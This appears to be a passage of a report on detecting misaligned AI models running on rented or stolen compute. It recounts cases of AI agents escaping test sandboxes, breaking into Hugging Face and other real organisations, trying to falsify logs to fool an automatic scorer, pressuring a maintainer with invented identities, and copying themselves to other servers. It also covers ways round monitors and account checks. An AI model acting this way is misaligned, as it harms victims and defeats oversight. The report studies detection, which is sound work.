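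The chips would also do only a small share of the world's AI work. AI providers worldwide process about 5 billion tokens a second, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, and Google accounts for about 1.2 billion of them. In vLLM's tests, eight H200s processed about 13,000 tokens a second, most of them input. A thousand eight-chip servers working at that speed would add less than 0.3% to the world total.

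### Why the trace is hard to single out

A rogue model that moves onto servers already in a building doesn't change the cooling equipment, so an analyst's estimate of the site's power stays the same. Even if the model needed extra servers, 120 kW would be far too little to notice, because an estimate for a whole site can be wrong by tens of percent.

The site's electricity use may hardly change either, because when chips are scarce, another customer would probably have rented the same servers and kept them busy. The 120 kW is therefore an upper estimate of the change.

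Someone with access to the building's network could learn a little more. Sastry and colleagues explain that chips serving customers need constant internet traffic, while chips in training usually read data stored nearby. This difference could help a compute provider tell inference from training, but much of its lawful business is also inference. A rogue model has no customers, so its traffic might differ from a public chatbot's, but it could still look much like that of a company whose agents write software or search for information.

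A single rogue agent wouldn't produce an unusual amount of text. If it wrote 100 tokens a second without stopping, it would produce 8.6 million tokens a day. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, nearly three times what the agent would produce.

An unfamiliar customer would not stand out either, because the leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI thinks much of the rest goes to smaller developers and people running open-weight models, and some goes to other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend videos or generate images.

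### The scale at which a rogue model would show up

The table assumes servers of eight H100s at 12 kW each and compares them with the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

| Servers | Power | Share of AI computing in operation | Most likely outward sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 kW | 0.00005% | The power bill of a small owner |
| 1,000 | 12 MW | 0.05% | A new building, if they are all in one place |
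| 20,000 | 240 MW | 1% | New buildings, if existing ones have no room |
| 200,000 | 2.4 GW | 10% | A shortage of chips |

A power bill is most useful for detection at the smallest scale. One server running all year uses about 105,000 kilowatt-hours, which a university department or small company would probably notice if the server was supposed to be switched off. In a large datacenter, the same amount would go unnoticed among other tenants' usage.

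Buildings start to provide evidence of a running model at around a thousand servers, but only if whoever runs the model puts the servers together on a new site. They have little reason to do that while they can rent servers. A deployment of 20,000 servers might not fit into spare capacity, and somebody might have to build for it. The new buildings would look like any others that compute providers are putting up to meet demand.

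A chip shortage would be a very late sign of a rogue model. Even 20,000 servers hold only 160,000 H100s, and a stock of chips that triples every year grows by that much in about three days. At 200,000 servers, the model would be using nearly as much computing power as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, which could affect prices. Epoch AI suspects that the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI was the main reason chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026.

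But that price rise also shows why a shortage would not point to a rogue model, since economists could explain the shortage by ordinary growth in demand. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips can produce grows 3.4-fold. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for agents' work is growing faster than that, but still less than half as fast as demand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their usage limits sooner at busy times.

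Compute providers would have better evidence much earlier. At the rough price above, a thousand servers would cost $120 million a year, which is a large account for most companies that rent out chips. The model could draw less attention by dividing the servers among many accounts and providers.

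## Where a misaligned model could run, and what exposed the cases of 2026

Who could find a misaligned model depends mostly on whose computers it uses, because whoever owns them or rents them out has the best records. There are five main situations.

| Where the model runs | What is physically new | Who holds the evidence | What facility detection adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own datacenter | Nothing | The developer, in the model's transcripts and its own network logs | The site's size and location, but nothing about the model |
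| A normal commercial service | Nothing | The company running the service, and customers whose computers the model works on | Nothing about the model |
| Servers rented under a false or borrowed identity | Nothing, unless the provider builds to meet the demand | The compute provider, in records of accounts, payments, chips and traffic | Nothing, unless roughly a thousand servers share one new site |
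| Stolen computing time | Nothing | The servers' owner and the owner's provider, in bills, chip use and security logs | Nothing |
| Privately owned hardware with copied or open weights | Anything from a home computer to a room of servers | The owner, the chip seller, and the electricity and internet companies | Possibly a site, if it draws more than about 10 MW |

A developer running its own model has by far the most evidence to work with. It can keep a transcript of everything the model reads, writes and does, and compare that transcript with logs of network traffic. A commercial service produces similar records, but the company holds some of them and its customers hold the rest. If an agent deletes files on a customer's computer, the customer may be the first to know.

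A compute provider knows much less about what its tenants' models are doing, because it doesn't normally read the models' output. When someone steals computing time, there isn't even a payment to examine, so the owner has to notice an unexplained bill or a busy server that should be idle.

Privately owned hardware leaves the fewest records, but it limits which models can run. A trillion-parameter model needs a whole server of datacenter chips, while small models need far less. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic experimented with cheap Android TV boxes and warned that small models could soon spread across household devices without any datacenter. Anthropic did not demonstrate a fully autonomous program of this kind outside its tests.

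An agent's commands can also take effect far from the chips that run the model. In July 2026, a model in its developer's datacenter broke into a company on another continent, so the victim had evidence too.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet.

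According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, an agent in training left a note on May 12 asking for a file it needed but couldn't reach. It left the note on an internal server that agents used to install software. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in the same server to reach the internet.

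OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. Around May 26 an internal team observed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27 a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic made the server unavailable, and investigators found that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, closed the gaps they had found, and resumed the tests on July 7. The leaders handling incidents did not yet know how significant the message board was.

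Agents were back on the internet on July 8. Two days later one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Between July 11 and July 13 agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did a smaller share.

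The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the events of July 7 to July 13 at OpenAI's request. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that 1,200 agents used the message board and sent 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to earlier that week, at most five days after the first command ran on the company's machines. Hugging Face's monitoring system uses language models to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security logs, and several warnings that fitted together exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face then had AI agents work through more than 17,000 recorded events, and they reconstructed the attack in hours instead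 of the usual days.

Hugging Face learned from these records what the attacker had done but not who it was. It could tell that an autonomous system was behind the attack, but it did not know which model the system used, or even whether the model was open-weight or one that a company ran as a service.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 19, an alert about unusual requests to identity systems led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run. Agents had triggered the alert by breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company describes those break-ins as separate from the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not broken into OpenAI's systems, the company would probably have taken longer to discover their role in the attack.

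The two companies connected the agents to the intrusion on July 20, 12 days after the agents got back onto the internet and a week after the attack ended. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and reported that it had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

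OpenAI needed several more days to account for everything, even on its own computers. By July 23 staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models had been shut down. They later found one more little-used version and shut it down on July 29.

OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to find solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer to any task and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had got by cheating. The agents also put a lot of work into trying to falsify the logs of their own actions. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and it found little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. The agents might have succeeded if the only logs had been ones they could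 edit. So when a model controls a rented server, the provider's records are more trustworthy than anything stored on the server.

OpenAI had left out several safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. It later ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on samples from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that agents with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product attacked systems outside the task less than 1% as often. These experiments were preliminary and run by the company that sells the product, but they suggest that a misbehaving model may be monitored more closely in a commercial service than in its developer's laboratory.

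### Intrusions that Anthropic found in old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Across six runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

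In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

The most damaging incident happened because a fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the system as real in all four runs and continued the attack.

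Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code for the Python programming language. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.

In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

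Anthropic's stored transcripts exposed the incidents, but only after somebody had a reason to search them. The victims' own records were not enough to raise an alarm. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but that didn't lead anyone to the model that had uploaded it.

In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first review had missed, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The AI agents used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August, seven months after the incident, while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million,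 which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

BTW Media warns against dividing the three incidents by the 141,006 runs to get a failure rate, because the runs used different models, tests and settings. The fourth incident is another reason for caution, since it was not in the original count.

Transcripts can also mislead whoever reads them. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the reasoning convinced them that its actions had no real consequences. Monitors that check and block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

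### Alarms from outgoing traffic

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected its own incident while the test was still running. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed on the morning of July 28 that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The people running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

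AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge across a total of 122 runs and deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most as part of one sustained effort by a single agent. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

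AISI's one-hour response was impressive, but the agents had been active since July 25. AISI says that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The agent was detected because it tried to disguise its traffic, and it might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had used an ordinary connection.

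A similar alarm, from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, exposed the cryptocurrency-mining agent ROME. The paper about it, *Let It Flow* (2025), predates the other cases. The first sign came from the firewall's alerts rather than from the measurements the researchers used to follow the training. The alerts covered traffic that looked like mining and attempts to reach the internal network.

The researchers first treated the alerts as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred irregularly over several runs. The researchers compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code. The model's logs for those episodes showed it starting the actions itself, though its tasks didn't require them. In one episode,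 it opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address.

The ROME researchers could trace the network alerts to the model because they also had its logs. A compute provider whose customer is a misaligned model would normally have only the alerts, and might well conclude, as the researchers did at first, that the cause was a hacker or a configuration error. The provider could still close the account, but it might never learn that a model had been acting on its own.

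### Whether these were ordinary security failures

Some commentators think explanations of these incidents focus too much on the models. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that explanations that look only at the model are weak, because security controls, tools and identity checks surround it. BTW Media treats Anthropic's cases as failures of control, because the tests let a model reach outside systems without any independent check on whether it was allowed to. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one outside firm built all four tests involved, and places the problem in the supply chain for such tests rather than in four separate models.

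Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to the server that became their message board, and its staff let a suspicious run continue. AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. All these models were also running without some of the safeguards that their developers use in commercial products. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls the conduct that AISI reported "genie behavior", suggesting a wish granted too literally.

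Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In one experiment, it restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did, although it made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

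Anthropic also simulated the situation, giving the model a task it could not complete within the rules. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The flaw in the test was the same for all three, so it cannot explain the difference. Ordinary security failures gave the models the opportunity, but how often they took it depended on the model.

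Who is right may not matter much for detection, because a badly secured test and a misaligned model both produce strange traffic, misused credentials and unexpected commands, and the same security logs record them. No satellite image, power record or building permit helped expose any of these cases.

The dispute affects how much we can learn about rogue AI from these cases. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing goals beyond its assigned task or trying to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents concealed a great deal, but mainly from an automatic scorer. A model trying to stay hidden on rented servers would have good reason not to scan 9,000 targets or crash a server with its messages. The cases therefore probably make detection look easier than it would be against such a model.

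Apart from some activity on the victims' machines, the models in these cases were also being tested or trained on systems that their operators controlled, and the operators had transcripts. METR's May 2026 finding about rogue deployments inside AI companies likewise concerns models on their developers' own systems. None of this is direct evidence about whether anyone would notice an independent model that had rented servers under a false name.

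### Copying onto other people's servers

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether an agent could break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. They told the agent to do this and gave it the target's address, but left it to find the server's security flaw and choose a method. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered questions.

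The models often refused. The success rates below leave out those runs.

| Model in control | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |

The two Qwen models are open-weight and copied themselves. Claude and GPT-5.4 could not do that, because their weights stay on their developers' computers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their results show how well a model can break in and install a copy, not whether it could escape from its developer. These abilities improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of its runs.

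Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of attempts from the first copy and 6% of attempts from the second. At these rates, an agent that could not retry a failed step would complete a chain of three copies about once in a thousand tries.

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain. The researchers rented four machines from commercial providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They put a different flaw in each of the last three and started the model once, on the Canadian machine. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to the other three without further help, and the last copy could have continued.

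This model runs on a single Nvidia A100, an older datacenter chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Air and colleagues add that it is small enough to run on a high-end home graphics card.

Copying does leave traces. The files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B total about 119 GB, and a server's owner might notice a transfer that large, unusual activity on the chips, new software serving a model, or scanning of the network. But companies that work with AI routinely move large models and start new model servers. The owner may also notice too late, since each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant in which companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion.

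The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection, and each stored a login where real applications rarely keep one. Outside a test, an agent would also have to find its own targets, and few servers on the internet have both a suitable chip and a weakness it could exploit. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

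The researchers told the models to copy themselves, so the experiment measured whether they could, not whether they were inclined to. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which AISI said it had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously in its tests, even though success on tasks measuring the ability had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Outside experts were not very alarmed. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert not involved in the study, as saying that malware has been copying itself between computers for decades. O'Reilly knew of no case outside testing where this had been done with a language model running on the infected machines. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than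 about AI getting out of control on its own. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) judged the threat in Anthropic's later warning to be less novel than it seems.

*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a report from October 2026, is closer to what the experts fear. It describes a malicious agent that looks for exposed language models to hijack and recruits other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. This would be real-world theft of computing time, but the agent as described takes over models that other people are already running rather than installing copies of itself on new machines.

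## Ways of finding a misaligned model on rented or stolen computers

A misaligned model on rented servers leaves most of its evidence in records that compute providers already keep. Providers track who uses their chips and how many, so that they can bill for them, and they monitor their machines for faults. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments use such records to enforce rules on AI, much as they use banks' records to fight money laundering. The proposal was mainly about companies that train very large models, but much of it also applies to finding a model that is already running.

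### What compute providers could do

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles:

- Securers protect the models and data on their machines with guards, firewalls and barriers between customers.
- Record keepers store facts about who used which chips and when, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- Verifiers check that customers are who they say they are and that their jobs match what they declared.
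- Enforcers limit or cut off a customer's access to chips.

One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that spreads from computer to computer like a worm. A provider can easily close an account, but it has to know which one, and they concluded that providers could not yet identify a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

From privacy policies and conversations with providers, Heim and colleagues worked out what providers can see and how easily a customer could falsify it.

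| What the provider could see | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
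| Code, data and model settings | No | Does not arise |

The chips used and the hours they ran are the hardest facts to falsify, but they don't show what a model is trying to do. Code and data would show the most, but providers deliberately build their services so that they normally can't look at either.

### Customer identification

At a minimum, a provider can check a customer's identity by asking for a name, an identity document, a company registration and payment details, and comparing them with official registers. For riskier customers, banks also find out who ultimately owns or controls the company, sometimes by commissioning an intelligence report. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could do the same.

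Proposed checks on customers who rent computing power would apply only to those renting enough to train a leading model, which means a small number of large companies. This spares everyone else the paperwork but leaves out a rogue model running on a single server. To cover that model, the threshold would have to fall to eight chips or fewer, which would also subject university groups, small companies and hobbyists to the checks.

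Customer identification targets servers rented under a false identity. It does little against stolen computing time, because the thief uses the account of someone who has already passed the check. It also misses privately owned hardware, unless the chip seller does similar checks. A company that offers a model as a commercial service could also identify its customers, though Heim and colleagues left such services out of their proposal.

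The check can fail even for rented servers. Heim and colleagues point to websites that claim to generate convincing photographs of fake identity documents, and expect that AI could also produce false business papers. The agent in AISI's July incident invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. A model could also persuade or pay a real person to open the account with genuine documents.

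An identity check is a poor way to detect a rogue model, since one with convincing identity documents looks like any other customer. The check is more useful after something else has raised suspicion, because it gives investigators a person or company to question. If nobody answers, or the person has never heard of the account, the provider has a good reason to suspend it.

### Billing and usage records

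A provider can also add up how much computing each account has used, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest version multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the hours of use and the share of top speed that such jobs usually reach. The result is an upper limit on the size of any single job the customer could have run. The provider already has the data because it uses the same records for billing.

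The method works well for large-scale training. By one estimate, a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a US reporting rule at the time. Very few customers rent on that scale. A rogue model on eight H100s could perform at most about 1/200 as many operations in a year, so no threshold designed for training would catch it.

A determined customer might split a large job among several providers to stay below a threshold, a tactic banks call "structuring". Heim and colleagues argue that this would be difficult for training, because a developer might need more than ten providers with enough chips, and the parts of the job would have to work together across all of them. That argument doesn't apply to running a finished model. Its copies don't have to exchange results, so a thousand servers could be spread over a hundred accounts without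 slowing down any copy.

Providers could look for suspicious patterns instead of large amounts of computing. They already use their records to detect fraud, and they share some information with other companies to do so. A fraud team might notice a stolen payment card, or a group of new accounts with nearly identical details, and close the accounts. This would be useful even if the team never learned that a model was behind them. The team would have much less to notice if the model paid with lawfully earned money.

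Billing records are more useful to the victims of stolen computing time, because they can compare the bill with what their staff meant to run. An AI company can make the same comparison in its own datacenter by looking for chips in use that no project requested. On privately owned hardware, the nearest equivalent is the electricity bill, and the owner may have installed the model themselves.

### Workload classification

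The provider could also measure what the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues expected large-scale training in 2024 to be recognisable because it would use tens of thousands of chips, keep them working at a fairly constant level, and produce regular patterns of traffic between them but little traffic to the internet. Six providers told them that they often collected such measurements already, to run their services better.

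*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a 2026 review of the electricity demands of AI, gives one reason why training and inference look different. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, so its hour-by-hour load resembles that of a large factory, while the load from inference rises and falls unpredictably.

Training and inference also involve different calculations. During inference, the chips pass each token forward through the network to get an output. During training, they also work backwards to find out how each weight contributed to the error, then update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it. The backward pass and the update also produce distinct patterns in a chip's power use.

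Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well a program could recognise these patterns. They ran 1,404 jobs, including training, inference, scientific calculations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. Once a second they recorded nine readings that the chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. The readings contain no code, weights or data.

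Their program correctly classified 98.2% of jobs as training or not training. It caught 98.9% of the training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Heim and colleagues reviewed earlier classifiers that had reached about 95% accuracy on a related task, and warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the program after each round. Against a family that was new to it, the program averaged 92.2%. Its worst results, between 43% and 87%, were against disguises based on knowledge of how an earlier version worked. But it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once, the case that matters for large models.

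The readings are trustworthy only if nobody has tampered with them. A tenant would find it hard to forge readings from machines the provider controls, but an AI company that owns its datacenter could send a regulator false readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore measured power from outside the chip, with a probe clamped around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200.

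Using 930 five-second recordings, the researchers separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When given examples of other kinds of disguise, their program caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the four methods tested. It caught only 48% to 88% of the fourth, a disguised form of light fine-tuning, but adding another rule raised this to at least 98%. The researchers tested only one chip, and a regulator using this method would need someone to install and guard a probe at every site.

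More detailed measurements may reveal the content of a job as well as its type. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals to reconstruct users' text from the choice of experts (the groups of parameters a model selects for each token). To protect privacy, a government would have to limit both what a probe records and who can read the recordings.

### Why inference does not reveal whose aims it serves

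All these tests were designed mainly to find training. A misaligned model that is only running would count as inference, so the correct result for it would be "not training". This is especially clear in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), where a verifier sees only the power reading for a whole site and wants to know whether a large training run is in progress. The negative case is the same site with inference in place of that run, and a rogue model would fall under it.

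Suppose two customers rent identical servers and run the same open-weight model. One is a shipping company whose agents book cargo. The other is the model itself, which uses a false name and is earning money to rent more servers. Both servers read documents, write messages and visit websites all day. Their power use may differ a little because they have different amounts to read and write, but the power readings don't show who chose the task.

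Measuring more closely doesn't solve this. Rahman and Tajdari's WAVE system distinguishes between families of inference jobs with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. Knowing the family might help someone look for a stolen model of an unusual design, but it wouldn't let them tell the shipping company's copy from the rogue one.

Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they will use the chips for, then checking the declaration against the measurements. This could expose a customer who declares inference but trains a model, but a rogue model could truthfully declare inference and pass the check.

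Workload classification is more promising where somebody knows exactly what the chips should be doing. A laboratory that uses certain servers only for weather simulations would have good reason to investigate if they began running a language model. The same goes for a server that should be idle. Researchers have already used chip measurements to find hidden cryptocurrency mining, which is a similar problem. Classification might also catch a rogue model that was retraining itself, but disguised light fine-tuning was the hardest case in both Rahman and Tajdari's paper and Gargiulo and Kulp's.

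Training and inference may become harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could grow more alike as developers put more computation into inference and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. It also finds that most proposed hardware controls are for training, and that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

### False alarms when rogue accounts are rare

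Even a test that did look for rogue models would have trouble if there were very few of them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that compute providers have a million rental accounts and that rogue models control ten. A test catches 99% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The expected results are:

rogue accounts flagged = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

lawful accounts flagged = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

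Only about 1% of the flagged accounts are rogue and the rest belong to innocent customers, even though the test is far better than anything available.

A second check would help a lot. Suppose it catches 90% of the rogue accounts it examines and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones.

| | Rogue accounts | Lawful accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the first test | 9.9 | about 1,000 |
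| Flagged by both | 8.9 | about 10 |

After the second check, nearly half of the remaining accounts are rogue, and there are few enough to investigate one by one. On average, the second check misses one rogue account that the first had flagged. It can be more intrusive than the first without affecting many people, because it covers about a thousand accounts instead of a million.

This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If the first flags accounts for constant internet traffic and the second also examines traffic, the same lawful companies will probably fail both. Calling the customer, or asking for evidence of a real business, would be a better second check because it uses different information.

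Running the test more often can also multiply false alarms. If it produced 1,000 new ones every day, they would total 365,000 a year. At the 3.06% false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, a single pass over a million accounts would wrongly flag about 30,000 as training models. They note that a provider could set a stricter threshold to avoid flagging lawful customers, but it would then miss more of what it was looking for.

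A report from a victim reduces false alarms much more than a better test would, because it leaves fewer accounts to check. Suppose a company traces an attack to a block of internet addresses used by 100 accounts, one of them rogue. The test from the illustration would still have a 99% chance of catching the rogue account, and only about a 10% chance of wrongly flagging any of the other 99.

Nobody can yet measure what share of rogue accounts a test would catch, because there are no known rogue accounts to try it on. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI systems have broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems, but classes full escape as still hypothetical. Providers could test their detection methods by running harmless agents on accounts opened for the purpose, but those agents would behave as their designers expected a rogue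 model to behave, and a real one might act differently.

### Developers' logs

A model's usage logs reveal much more about its aims than power readings do. A developer can store the requests the model receives, its reasoning, its answers and the commands it gives, and have another model search them for signs of misalignment. These logs cover models the developer runs in its own datacenter or offers as a commercial service. They also cover an agent whose software runs on a rented server but sends its requests to a commercial model.

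This method also intrudes more on privacy, because the logs contain the questions and documents of everyone who uses the service, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with rogue AI.

OpenAI tightened this kind of monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of sufficiently capable models. If a person doesn't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes, the activity stops automatically. Tests on the old records reportedly showed that the new monitoring would have caught the incident before it grew.

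The method depends on the model's written reasoning being readable and honest. MindStudio describes a newer design in which a model does part of its reasoning as internal numbers, so the written text may leave out much of what led to an action. Misleading text is already a problem: Anthropic found that Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation fooled the monitors that later read them.

Sometimes there are no logs to search, because many business customers want a promise that the company running the model will keep none of their data. This is reasonable, but it means that nobody can search for an incident months later, as Anthropic did. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Monday* that some providers were found to be breaking this promise, and that OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services, removed 125 offers that had carried it.

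The biggest gap in detection occurs when a model runs outside its developer's service. If somebody runs an open-weight model or a stolen copy of a closed model on a rented server, the developer receives no logs. Any transcripts are on that server, where the model may be able to change or delete them.

### Alarms raised by possible victims

A victim can detect an attack without knowing that a model is behind it. Security software records what normally happens on a company's network, such as who logs in, from where, and how much data leaves. It raises an alarm when activity departs from this pattern. The data are mostly about the company's own staff, customers and machines, so this method doesn't require watching the public.

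Detection by the victim can work in all five situations, because the victim doesn't need to know where the model runs. Hugging Face found a model intruding on its systems this way while the model was running in OpenAI's datacenter. If the model runs on stolen computing time, the server's owner is also a victim, and may notice an unfamiliar login or a chip that is busy when it should be idle.

Once an attack is detected, investigators still have to trace it back to the model. A victim can usually pass on the internet addresses that the attack came from, and the provider that owns those addresses can use its customer identification and usage records to find out which account was using them. Tracing the attack may still take a while if the attacker went through several hijacked machines, each with a different owner.

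Many victims never notice anything, as Anthropic found when it contacted organisations that Claude had broken into. Large technology companies can pay for constant monitoring, but a small firm or a volunteer software project often can't.

A rogue model may also go a long time without breaking into anyone's computers. It could do paid work under a false name and rent servers with the money, leaving no intrusion for security software to detect. The provider's records matter most in this situation, but they are least useful for identifying a customer that pays on time and behaves normally.

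### Reading the content of jobs

The most intrusive method is to inspect the computing job itself. An inspector could see which model was loaded, its instructions, what it had written and which accounts it was using. Of the six methods, only this one could directly show the aims of a model on a rented server before it had harmed anyone.

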